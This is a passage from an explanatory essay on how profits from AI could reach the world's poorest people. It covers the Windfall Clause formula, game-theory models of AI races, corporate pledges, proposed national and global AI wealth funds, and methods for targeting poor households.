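Shared institutions are more promising. AI companies depend on international trade and on laws that protect intellectual property, and most of the world's poor had no say in either. If automation closed off the factory work through which poor countries have often caught up, people would lose out under rules that others had chosen. That harm is still a prediction, but Pogge's test can apply without it, because the test is only whether a workable alternative would prevent severe poverty. An AI boom might make an alternative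 much cheaper, which would make it harder to justify leaving things as they are. But a boom in shipping or medicine would have the same effect, so this is no reason to charge AI companies in particular.

Pogge's argument from violent history has a similar limitation. AI companies are too young to have taken part in colonialism, although their home countries' wealth and universities partly came from it. The companies' innocence does not defeat his argument, because he never tried to identify culprits. His argument gives everyone at the top a reason to accept less inequality, whatever industry they work in.

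So the grounds mostly support sharing by rich people in general, and only the use of land, fuel and minerals connects the debt to an AI company specifically. Pogge noticed a similar problem in a rival proposal, the economist James Tobin's tax on currency trades. He supported the tax, which he thought might be cheaper to collect than his dividend, even though he saw no reason why currency traders in particular should pay to end poverty. A voluntary promise avoids this problem because a company can commit to giving money away without anyone having to prove that it owes it.

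### The Windfall Clause and its formula

The Windfall Clause works like an income tax with four brackets, which depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product (GWP). O’Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration rather than a firm proposal:

| Part of the year's profit | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
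| From 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

As with tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A company with a profit of 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP), and 20% of the last 1% (0.2% of GWP). It would owe 0.209% of GWP in total, or about a tenth of its profit. A company with a profit of *p* percent of GWP, where *p* is between 1 and 10, owes 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) percent of GWP.

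At the 2023 level of world output, the sums would be as follows:

| Annual profit | Share of GWP | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310 billion | 0.29% | $2 billion | 0.7% |
| $1.07 trillion | 1% | $9.6 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.14 trillion | 2% | $224 billion | 10.5% |
| $5.35 trillion | 5% | $866 billion | 16.2% |
| $10.7 trillion | 10% | $1.94 trillion | 18.1% |

The top row is what NVIDIA would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one company above the first bracket, the oil producer Saudi Aramco.

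The Windfall Clause uses a 1% rate because that is roughly what large American companies already give to charity, and a 20% rate because that is slightly below a typical corporate tax rate. The small early payments are meant to give the company and the charity some practice, and to make it harder for the company to tell a court later that it had never meant the promise. Because the amount owed rises smoothly, a company always keeps more money by earning more.

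### Why a company could lawfully sign

Company directors have a legal duty to serve the company's interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many of the largest American firms are incorporated. Its courts usually defer to directors and accept that charity can benefit a company through goodwill. But they expect a gift to be reasonable, and for guidance they look at tax law, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income, a limit that a large windfall payment would exceed.

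O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by what it was likely to cost when the company made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually earned Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion before tax, but nobody could have called them excessive at the time.

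O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing the Windfall Clause for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

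This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If a company today had a 10% chance of owing the same yearly sum starting in ten years, signing would cost about $170 billion by the same method. Directors would find it much harder to defend spending that amount on goodwill.

Once a company had signed, the promise would probably bind it. If the charity agreed to do something in return, such as publicise the company's giving, the two would have an ordinary contract. American courts tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing back. Shareholders would normally have about three years from the signing to object. O'Keefe and colleagues think a court would be reluctant to take money from an innocent charity afterwards, but they admit that nobody has tested such an unusual contract.

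### Who would hand out the money

Companies would sign the contract with a "distributor", the body that receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest four tests for choosing a distributor. It should be effective, which in the broadest sense means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. It should be accountable, so that the people in charge can't favour their friends or their own country. It should be legitimate, with some way for the people it serves to be heard. And companies should be willing to accept it. These aims can conflict. A company may be more willing to sign if it can influence the spending, but that influence gives everyone else less reason to trust the distributor.

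They sketch three possible distributors in an appendix:

| | Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Windfall Trust | AI for Good Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Experts in health, economics and other fields | Trustees | An oversight body that funds specialist teams |
| What the money does | Pays for the projects that most improve welfare | Benefits every living person, or every adult, equally | Pays for AI projects that serve the UN's development goals |
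| Main safeguard | Several experts approve each grant, and none can mainly benefit their own country | Beneficiaries can hold trustees to their legal duties | Governments, firms, experts and elected members share control |
| Appeal to the company | Publicity for successful projects | Goodwill from everyone, and possibly an offer to buy the firm | Publicity for AI, and a part in the work |

The worst-off would get very different amounts under the sketches. If a company earning 2% of GWP paid its $224 billion to the trust, and the trustees passed it on at once, each person alive would get about $27. The wellbeing fund could instead spend all of it on the 811 million people below the $3.00 poverty line, or about $276 each. The fund suits someone who gives priority to the worst-off, while the trust suits someone who thinks everyone owns an equal share.

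They also need different information. The trust can ignore incomes because it gives equal shares. The wellbeing fund needs evidence about which projects work and whom they help, but it could support a malaria programme in a poor district without knowing what any household there earns. The AI for Good Fund needs no list of recipients because it pays for research and tools. It is the least certain to help the poorest, since a farmer without a phone or a nearby clinic may never benefit from a better diagnostic system.

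O'Keefe and colleagues do not choose between the sketches. They also leave open whether every country should get an equal share, whether shares should be proportional to population, and whether poorer countries should get more or get it sooner. They point out that people in other countries might resent a fund that spent everything in the poorest ones, even if that did the most good. They suggest guaranteeing every country some amount, but that would leave less for the places that need it most.

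### Hidden profits, late payments and broken promises

A company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would look for ways around its contract. It might move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, as companies do to avoid tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. The company might sell its AI to another that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would lose money if it sold the AI for less than it was worth. It could not legally pay everything to shareholders first, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends.

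None of this helps if a company really has little profit because it spends its income on growth. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, shortly before investors valued it at about $2 trillion. A company could become enormously valuable and powerful and owe nothing for years. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payments on market value instead, which is harder to disguise, but a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

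The payments could also come too late, or never. People may lose their jobs long before any firm earns 1% of GWP, and competition may keep every firm below that level. Ten companies that each earned 0.9% of GWP would together owe 0.08% of GWP, or $86 billion. A single company with the same total profit would owe 1.609%, or $1.7 trillion, twenty times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for the unlikely case in which one firm becomes extraordinarily rich, and that other cases need other policies. This is a fair defence, but it means nobody can rely on the clause as the main source of money for the poor.

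A company rich enough to owe a fortune might refuse to pay. It could outspend the charity in court, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the charity's legal costs and giving the charity access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They accept that this may not be enough, because no contract can guarantee that courts will still control such a company.

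A company's offer to share its windfall can be refused. The mining firm Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

Governments could tax windfalls instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the clause to stop them. Taxes have more democratic authority and are harder to escape. But most of the revenue would stay in the country that collected it, and a charity can sign one company up to the clause without first persuading a legislature.

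### Spreading ownership in advance

Some people would rather change who owns AI companies than wait for the owners to give money away. This approach is called predistribution because it changes what people receive before taxes and donations. Pogge makes a related point when he objects to calling the global resources dividend "redistribution", since that word implies that the original division of wealth was acceptable and only needs correcting afterwards.

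In one version, a fund would buy shares in AI companies and hold them for a large group of people, perhaps everyone in the world. They would receive dividends, along with votes they could not sell. Since the fund would own shares from the start, its income would grow along with the companies, and it would not matter whether the profits went to one firm or ten. The votes would also give the public some control over AI, whereas the Windfall Clause shares the profits but leaves control with the companies.

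The main problem with buying shares is the price. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a tenth of Anthropic would cost $200 billion, whereas a company can sign the Windfall Clause without paying anything up front. O'Keefe and colleagues add that companies often have defences that stop any one buyer from acquiring more than 10% to 15% of their shares. Some, including Google's parent Alphabet, are structured so that nobody can buy meaningful control. A fund with large holdings in several competing firms might also break competition law. A government could seize shares, but in the United States it would probably have to compensate the owners.

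A company could combine the two ideas by promising shares instead of cash, which the charity would receive only if profits or market value passed some level. This could also answer the worry that investors will avoid companies that have signed the clause, because a company could sell new investors shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the charity's.

### When firms would choose to join

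Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use game theory to study when companies would want to sign such a clause. They start from an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI, in which each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that the world avoids a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

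In the model, how much a company risks depends on its enmity, *e*, which is how much it minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If all the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin *Δ*, the leader chooses a level of care of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the level of care is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

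A Windfall Clause makes winning less important because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value. Suppose the winner must give away half, and every company thinks a dollar given to these causes is worth 80% as much as a dollar it wins. By the model's formulas, the level of care in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The expected value of the race to the winner also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.65, because the winner gains more from avoiding disaster than it loses by donating.

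Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit from joining the Windfall Clause under a wide range of assumptions, and have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In their standard case with two companies, both would promise the entire windfall as long as they thought giving it away was no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. Companies often still want the clause after they learn who is ahead, which suggests they would not rush to abandon it.

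The effect would be much smaller at the rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. A company that earned 2% of GWP would give away about a tenth of its profit, which in the same example raises the level of care only from 0.4 to about 0.44. In the model, the clause is also binding only if every competitor signs, so one firm could block it. And a leader so far ahead that it can already be fully careful gains nothing by signing, although it is the company most likely to earn a windfall.

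In the model, companies are more willing to join if they like the causes they would be paying for. They may prefer medical research to cash for destitute strangers, so a clause written to attract signatures might do less for the worst-off.

### What AI companies have promised so far

No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, but companies have made smaller promises of this kind. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits in some form, and it followed through the next year.

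OpenAI, which helped to fund the work of O'Keefe and colleagues, came closest to such a commitment. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In an extreme case, this could have raised more than the Windfall Clause, because the nonprofit would have received all of the excess rather than 20% or 50% of it.

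OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. It announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation would receive more shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The foundation now benefits from any increase in OpenAI's value, even one far too small to have reached the old cap, but it has given up its claim to everything above the cap.

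The stake resembles predistribution, except that a foundation owns it instead of the public. It does not yet provide much spending money, because the company loses billions of dollars a quarter and has no profits to pay out. To raise money from the stake, the foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them. The stake also does not commit any money to the poorest people. The foundation's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and it said its first $25 billion would go to health and to protection against the risks of AI.

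At Anthropic, the main promise comes from individuals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the offer price in November, that would be worth about $120 billion. The pledge does not oblige Anthropic to give away any of its profits.

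## Deciding whether the money crosses borders

A government can require companies to share profits they have so far only promised to share, but it answers to its own citizens. Most plans for sharing AI wealth that had political backing in 2026 would pay the people of one country, usually the United States, where very few of the 811 million people below the extreme poverty line live.

### Plans that pay one country's citizens

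In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that included a "public wealth fund". The fund would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI and could pay the returns directly to them, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder pointed out that the document does not say who would finance the fund. The document deals mostly with the United States but says that solutions "must ultimately be global". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called the ideas early and exploratory. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in August, announced grants to 14 outside projects.

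OpenAI has also talked to the White House about donating shares to start such a fund. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* put the stake at 1% to 5% of the company, with no final terms agreed. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, 5% would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. A fund that paid out a twentieth of its value every year would send each American about $10 a year.

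Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A company would owe the tax once its yearly AI receipts reached $200 million, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Seven commissioners would vote the shares, and the fund would spend 5% of its value each year on direct payments and services such as health care. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated that this could provide more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America.

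Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from the knowledge of all humanity. He told the Senate that the wealth "must benefit humanity", as Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reported, but the bill would pay only Americans. Someone in Kenya whose writing helped to train a model would get nothing. The yearly payout of $350 billion would be worth very different amounts to different groups:

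| Who shares $350 billion a year | Number of people | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | About 340 million | About $1,000 |
| Everyone alive | About 8.2 billion | About $43 |
| Everyone below the $3.00 line | 811 million | About $430 |

Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders or another member would then have to introduce it again.

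President Trump has spoken in similar terms but has not proposed a law. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that he was exploring government stakes in AI companies as a way to enrich Americans. When TIME later asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In November he said he would have loved a stake in NVIDIA but worried about the legal problems.

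By the count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the US government already owns shares in 41 companies, including about 10% of the chip-maker Intel. But Congress could spend the proceeds on roads or tax cuts, and nobody has published a rule for passing them on to individuals.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has planned a simpler payment of NT$10,000 (roughly $300) a person. This is much less than Sanders's figure, but a government can pay it out of ordinary revenue without first acquiring half an industry.

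### Dividends that depend on membership

National funds have a practical advantage because they can ignore need. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident the same dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year ($1,000 in 2025). Officials have to check that applicants live in Alaska, but not what they earn. The dividend therefore goes to wealthy Alaskans as well as poor ones, and excludes poor people who live elsewhere.

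The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, shares its casino profits with its members. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* puts the payments at $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until they are adults. Tribal law entitles members to their payments, Yelizarova writes, whereas Alaskans do not own their state's fund, so the state can cut the dividend when its budget is short.

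Iran adopted a membership rule after trying to base payments on need. When the government prepared to cut its subsidies on fuel and bread, it asked households to report their incomes and sorted them into groups. So many people objected to their classification that the government abandoned the groups. From late 2010 it offered every Iranian living in the country the same amount, then worth about $45 a month. Afghan refugees, who were among the poorest people in Iran, did not qualify.

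In all these places somebody had already decided who belonged, so officials could work from a list of residents, members or citizens. A rule like this costs little to run, is hard to dispute, and suits Paine's idea of a common inheritance. But it only helps the worst-off if they are members, and if an American AI fund used it, nearly all of them would be excluded.

### Schemes that would pay people everywhere

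The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that began as a project at the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, wants to extend membership to all of humanity. It shares its name with one of the distributors sketched in the Windfall Clause report. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share. AI companies would provide the initial money, and the trust would distribute income from its investments, starting with the most economically vulnerable people and working towards an income floor for everyone.

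Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, calls the payment a "global dividend" rather than charity, because AI companies build on public data and centuries of accumulated human knowledge. She suggests giving the companies the copyright exemptions they want in exchange for an income for everyone else. She considers the Windfall Clause a useful start but probably not enough.

Yelizarova considers three other sources of money and sees problems with each. A fund could buy shares in the companies, if its managers knew early enough which ones would become rich. AI developers could make large customers pay into the fund when they automate jobs, but this would require the developers to cooperate. Governments could tax AI profits and send part of the revenue abroad, and she thinks they might do so if falling wages left too few people able to buy things. She points out that governments created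 the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1944, after a depression and during a war. This shows that states can build global institutions in a crisis, but neither institution pays individuals, and both give richer members more votes.

These schemes are supposed to give everyone an equal claim, yet they would pay the poorest first, which creates some tension. A trustee can reconcile the two by treating the early years as a queue in which the people who need the money most collect first. But the trustee would then have to know who needs it most, a problem that a membership dividend avoids. Yelizarova's version would make this much easier by starting with the poorest communities rather than the poorest individuals.

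### Whether poor countries would gain anyway

The case for sending money abroad would be weaker if AI raised incomes in poor countries without that money. The World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report* is fairly optimistic. According to Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, the report estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make much more productive are closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%.

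Realtid's *Världsbanken* reports the Bank's estimate that AI could raise long-run growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in rich ones. Optimists and pessimists can both be right, because developing countries would grow faster than before, but the growth lead that lets them catch up with rich countries would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

Rich countries may gain more from AI because they already employ the people who can use it. Björkegren, in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, notes that fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Firms are mostly using AI to support existing managers and professionals, so countries with few of them have fewer opportunities to use it. AI also works badly where shops and clinics keep no digital records.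 Björkegren thinks fully automated services might help poor countries more than assistants for experts, because a small manufacturer could then get a design or an advertising campaign without hiring anybody. He doubts that millions of artificial data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, which are mainly held back by other problems.

Poor countries could benefit from AI they do not use themselves. *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) models trade between countries and finds that those slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports. In its central estimates, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country.

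Delay matters more when growth is fast. If one country follows the same path as another but ten years behind, the leader is 22% richer when incomes grow by 2% a year and about 160% richer when they grow by 10%. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this widening gap to cyclists spreading out when they reach a downhill stretch.

Another model, in *What will AI do to global inequality*, separates wages from ownership. It divides the world into a North with many skilled workers and a South with many unskilled ones, and assumes that trade equalizes wages across the two regions for workers of the same skill level. When AI replaces skilled workers, their wages fall and unskilled wages rise. Average wages in the two regions then converge, so AI makes the world more equal if only wages are counted.

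Profits have the opposite effect. The model initially gives the North 80% of the income from owning AI and the South 20%. Since about four-fifths of the population lives in the South, each Northerner receives sixteen times as much of this income as each Southerner. The total gap between the regions grows unless the South receives around two-thirds of the AI income, but the South actually owns only a few percent of AI capital. Even when the gap grows, the South does not become poorer in absolute terms.

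The model leaves out growth and attributes all differences in income between countries to skills, which explain perhaps half of them. It also depends on AI companies keeping large profits. If competition pushed the price of AI down to the cost of running it, the gain would go to users around the world instead of to owners. Uncertainty about competition also makes it unclear whether any firm will earn a windfall. A fund would therefore probably have the most money in the cases where poor countries most need a share of it.

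A poor country could not easily make up for this with its own national fund. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that in countries behind the technological frontier, some of the income from capital and AI may go abroad. This would make those countries more equal, because their richest residents would have less, but it would also leave less to share.

### What transfers could and could not change

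*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026), by the economists Daniel Björkegren, David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren, divides work into three kinds, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Some work, such as expert judgement and management, becomes more valuable alongside AI. AI can replace other work, such as routine programming and translation, and it affects low-skilled work less. Poor countries have a lot of low-skilled work and little of the work that AI makes more valuable.

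This difference matters most if the supply of AI is limited. A firm with experts to direct an AI system earns more from each hour of its use, so it will pay more for that hour. When there are too few chips and power stations to serve everyone, rich countries can bid the price up until firms in poor countries can't use AI at a profit, even though no rule bars them from using it. The price of AI as good as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in three years, while the price of electricity took a century to fall that far. Poor countries will therefore probably be able to afford basic AI. The fall in price is weaker evidence that they will be able to afford the most advanced systems, which need far more computing power.

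In the paper's optimistic scenarios, poor countries acquire the skills that go with AI and catch up faster, while in the pessimistic ones they lack the workers and infrastructure to use it. The income gap between rich and poor countries widens by at least 40% in about half of all the scenarios.

Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren also tested remedies. e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou* reports that subsidising computing power for poor countries was extremely inefficient. Transfers would not stop the gap from widening even if rich countries gave away 5% of their GDP every year. In the model, a faster spread of knowledge, technology and management practices from abroad did work.

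The result for transfers is less bad for a windfall fund than it sounds. Suppose, in a simplified world, that there are four people in poor countries with incomes of $5,000 a year for each person in a rich country with $50,000, a ratio of 10 to 1. If AI raises the rich income to $70,000 and leaves the poor one unchanged, the ratio rises by 40%, to 14 to 1. If the rich person then gives away 5%, or $3,500, each of the four others receives $875.

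| | Rich income | Poor income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10.0 |
| After AI | $70,000 | $5,000 | 14.0 |
| After AI and a 5% transfer | $66,500 | $5,875 | 11.3 |

The gap is still wider than it was before AI, but everyone in the poor countries is 17.5% better off. Someone living on $1,000 a year would have nearly twice as much. If rich countries produce even half of the world's output, 5% of their GDP is about $2.7 trillion, around thirty times the global poverty gap under the old $2.15-a-day line. The wider gap shouldn't discourage a donor who wants to end destitution, though one who wants average incomes in Ethiopia to catch up with those in France should probably spend the money on spreading technology.

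The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the gloomy forecast comes from peculiar assumptions. According to e15, AI in the model makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but has no effect on farm productivity. Yet AI already improves rain forecasts, controls irrigation and helps breeders develop hardier crops, which matter more to most poor households than cheap contracts do. Africans also seem unlikely to run out of uses for legal advice quickly, since most cannot afford a lawyer today.

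Cowen's point about farming is strong because so many of the extremely poor are farmers, though Björkegren's doubts about data scientists on smallholdings count against it. Field trials can measure how much harvests rise with better forecasts. e15 also argues more broadly that nearly everyone's income can rise even as the gap widens. For a fund concerned with how badly off people are, the change in incomes is the right measure, rather than the gap.

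But a country's average income can rise without the poorest benefiting. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) measured how concentrated the value of AI use is within each country, on an index where 1 means that a small group of professionals generates virtually all of it. Developing economies score close to 1, and high-income economies average between 0.4 and 0.5. The index measures who uses AI, not who eventually benefits, so it would miss a farmer whose government uses AI to send out better forecasts. Still, it gives little reason to expect the direct gains to reach landless labourers soon.

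### Whether voters would send money abroad

Politicians who share AI wealth at home can expect votes in return, but foreigners cannot vote for them. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that ordinary democratic politics could therefore go very badly for people in poor countries, and notes that there is little precedent for large and lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Official foreign aid came to about a third of 1% of donor countries' national income in 2024, so the 5% transfer in the model would be about fifteen times as large.

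Surveys are more encouraging. *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (2023), by the economists Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch, reports on surveys of 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries. Majorities supported a global tax on the very rich that would help finance poor countries, even in the countries whose citizens would pay. The economists also asked 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions that would fund an equal cash payment to every adult in the world. Three-quarters of the Europeans and more than half of the Americans supported the plan, even after reading that the average person in their country would lose money.

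The people surveyed gave up nothing by saying yes, whereas an American AI fund would present them with a choice of roughly $1,000 for themselves or $430 for a stranger. Support could also fall once opponents started to campaign. Even so, the answers suggest that a plan which kept most of the money at home and sent a fixed part abroad would have some chance of winning support. None of the American plans sends a fixed part abroad.

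### Dividing a global fund among countries

A fund that sends money across borders must decide how much each country gets. It could give every state the same amount, as the United Nations General Assembly gives every state one vote. With about 193 states, each would get $1.8 billion of a $350 billion payout. That is around $180,000 per person in Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, and a little over one dollar per person in India. Small states would like the rule, but such unequal treatment of people is hard to defend when the money is meant for individuals.

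The fund could instead divide the money by population, in line with the principle of equal shares, or by the estimated number of poor people, which is closer to the Priority View. Suppose a fund has $6 billion for three countries:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 150 million | 40 million |
| Poverty rate | 10% | 6% | 50% |
| Poor people | 1 million | 9 million | 20 million |
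| Equal amount per state | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| By population | $0.3 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| By number of poor | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $4 billion |

Now suppose that nobody can tell who is poor in any of the countries, so each country divides its money equally among its residents. Poor people then receive 15% of the $6 billion if the fund divides it by population, 22% if it gives each country the same amount, and 35% if it divides it by the number of poor people in each country. Dividing by the number of poor people more than doubles their share compared with dividing by population, without requiring anyone to classify households. The gain comes entirely from sending more money to countries where a larger share of people are poor.

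National estimates can support this step because it is much easier to measure a poverty rate than to identify which households are poor. If a survey interviews *n* households chosen at random and finds that a share *p* are poor, the margin of error is about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a rate of 50%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for 5,000 households and 4.5 points for 500. The size of the country hardly matters, so 5,000 interviews are about as informative in a country of 50 million as in one of five million. Real surveys interview clusters of neighbours, which widens the margins, but they would still easily distinguish Country C from Country B. The survey of Country C shows only that any household it did not visit has a roughly one in two chance of being poor.

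Old surveys are a bigger worry than small ones. New data from a single country can add millions of people to the World Bank's count of the poor, and a fund that relied on the previous estimate would have underpaid that country for years. The fund could set aside some money for corrections, or base a country's share partly on its population when its latest survey is very old.

The number of poor people also doesn't measure how poor they are. The fund could instead use each country's poverty gap, which the same surveys can estimate.

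Pogge refused to base countries' shares of his dividend on the number of poor people, because governments could then gain by keeping them poor. A government could also gain by exaggerating the number, which is easier. The fund could reduce both temptations by paying for independent surveys and fixing each country's share for several years at a time, which would delay any reward. Paying residents directly would also help, because officials would not control the money.

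Dividing the money better among countries does little for poor people in a country like B. The fund sends Country B $12 per resident, compared with $100 in Country C, and B's nine million poor people live among 141 million who are not poor. To send them more without also paying everyone around them, the fund would need to know where in the country they live or which households are poor.

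## Ways of finding poor households, and how often they miss

Six percent of the people in Country B are poor, so a fund that chose 6% of the country's households by lottery would miss about 94% of the poor ones. Any other method has to reach enough additional poor households to justify its cost.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods in three sub-districts of southern Bangladesh. The researchers worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, which paid 22,000 households there about $300 each. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households in detail, then calculated how many of the poorest 21% each method would have found if it could select only 21% of households. They did the same with data from Togo, where GiveDirectly and the government ran a programme called Novissi in 2021 for the poorest 29% of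 the households it screened.

| Method | Poor households missed, Bangladesh | Poor households missed, Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 79% | 71% |
| Choosing the poorest places | 76% | 52% |
| Community meeting | 74% | Not tested |
| Phone records | 68% | 50% |
| Scorecard of about ten questions | 58% | 39% |
| Proxy means test | 48% | 37% |

"Poor" here means the poorest households in the sample, whether or not they fall below an international poverty line. Each method selects as many households as there are poor ones, so for every poor household it misses, it selects one that isn't poor. Out of 1,000 households in Bangladesh, 210 count as poor. The proxy means test selects 109 of them and 101 of the other 790, an inclusion error of 13%.

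### Choosing places

The simplest method is to rank districts or villages by estimated poverty and pay everyone in the poorest ones. This requires a good poverty map. In Bangladesh, researchers used an index that combines official statistics, such as infant mortality, with satellite measurements of night-time light and built-up land.

The index barely helped there. Choosing the poorest "unions", the areas just below a sub-district, missed 76% of poor households, and choosing villages or neighbourhoods was no better. The three sub-districts were small and similar to one another, so most of the differences in consumption were between neighbours. Togo's data covered the whole country, and choosing its poorest cantons missed 52% of poor households, compared with 71% for the lottery. Maps are therefore most useful for first dividing a national budget among areas.

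A programme in a very poor region can also look more accurate than it is. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme operates in four of the country's poorest counties, where almost everyone is extremely poor, so nearly any recipient would count as correctly chosen by national standards. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) compared recipients only with other people in those counties. By that measure, the programme missed about 70% of the households it should have paid, compared with 80% for a lottery, even though it combined community selection with a proxy means test.

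### Predicting consumption from a household's traits

To build a proxy means test, officials start with a survey that records what a sample of households consume, along with traits such as their roofs, appliances and number of children. A regression estimates how much each trait raises or lowers expected consumption. Enumerators then record the same traits door to door for everyone else, and a computer uses the regression to predict each household's consumption. The programme pays households whose predicted consumption is below a cutoff.

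Suppose the formula starts at $3.20 a day per person, adds $1.40 for a refrigerator and subtracts $0.40 for each child. It predicts $2.00 for a family with three children and no refrigerator, which qualifies if the cutoff is $2.50. It predicts $4.20 for the family next door, which has one child and a refrigerator. If the father next door falls ill and the family starts to skip meals, the prediction stays at $4.20 as long as the family keeps the refrigerator.

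Officials have to be able to check the traits they use to identify poor households. Sahoo and colleagues drew their list from tests that governments had used. They left out the age of the house, the use of fertiliser, food insecurity and total income because an enumerator would find these hard to verify. Some of these traits would probably have improved the predictions.

R², one measure of a formula's accuracy, is the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains. Hanna and Olken fitted formulas with 82 traits in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, then tested them on other households. The typical R² was between 0.53 and 0.66. The fit is worse in much of Africa. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports values from 0.12 in Ethiopia to 0.50 in Burkina Faso across nine countries.

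More sophisticated algorithms have not helped much. In the same nine countries, XGBoost, a machine-learning method, ranked households slightly less accurately than ordinary regression in all nine and explained less of the variation in five. In Bangladesh, a proxy means test that used a random forest, another machine-learning method, found 48% of the poor, while one that used ordinary regression found 51%.

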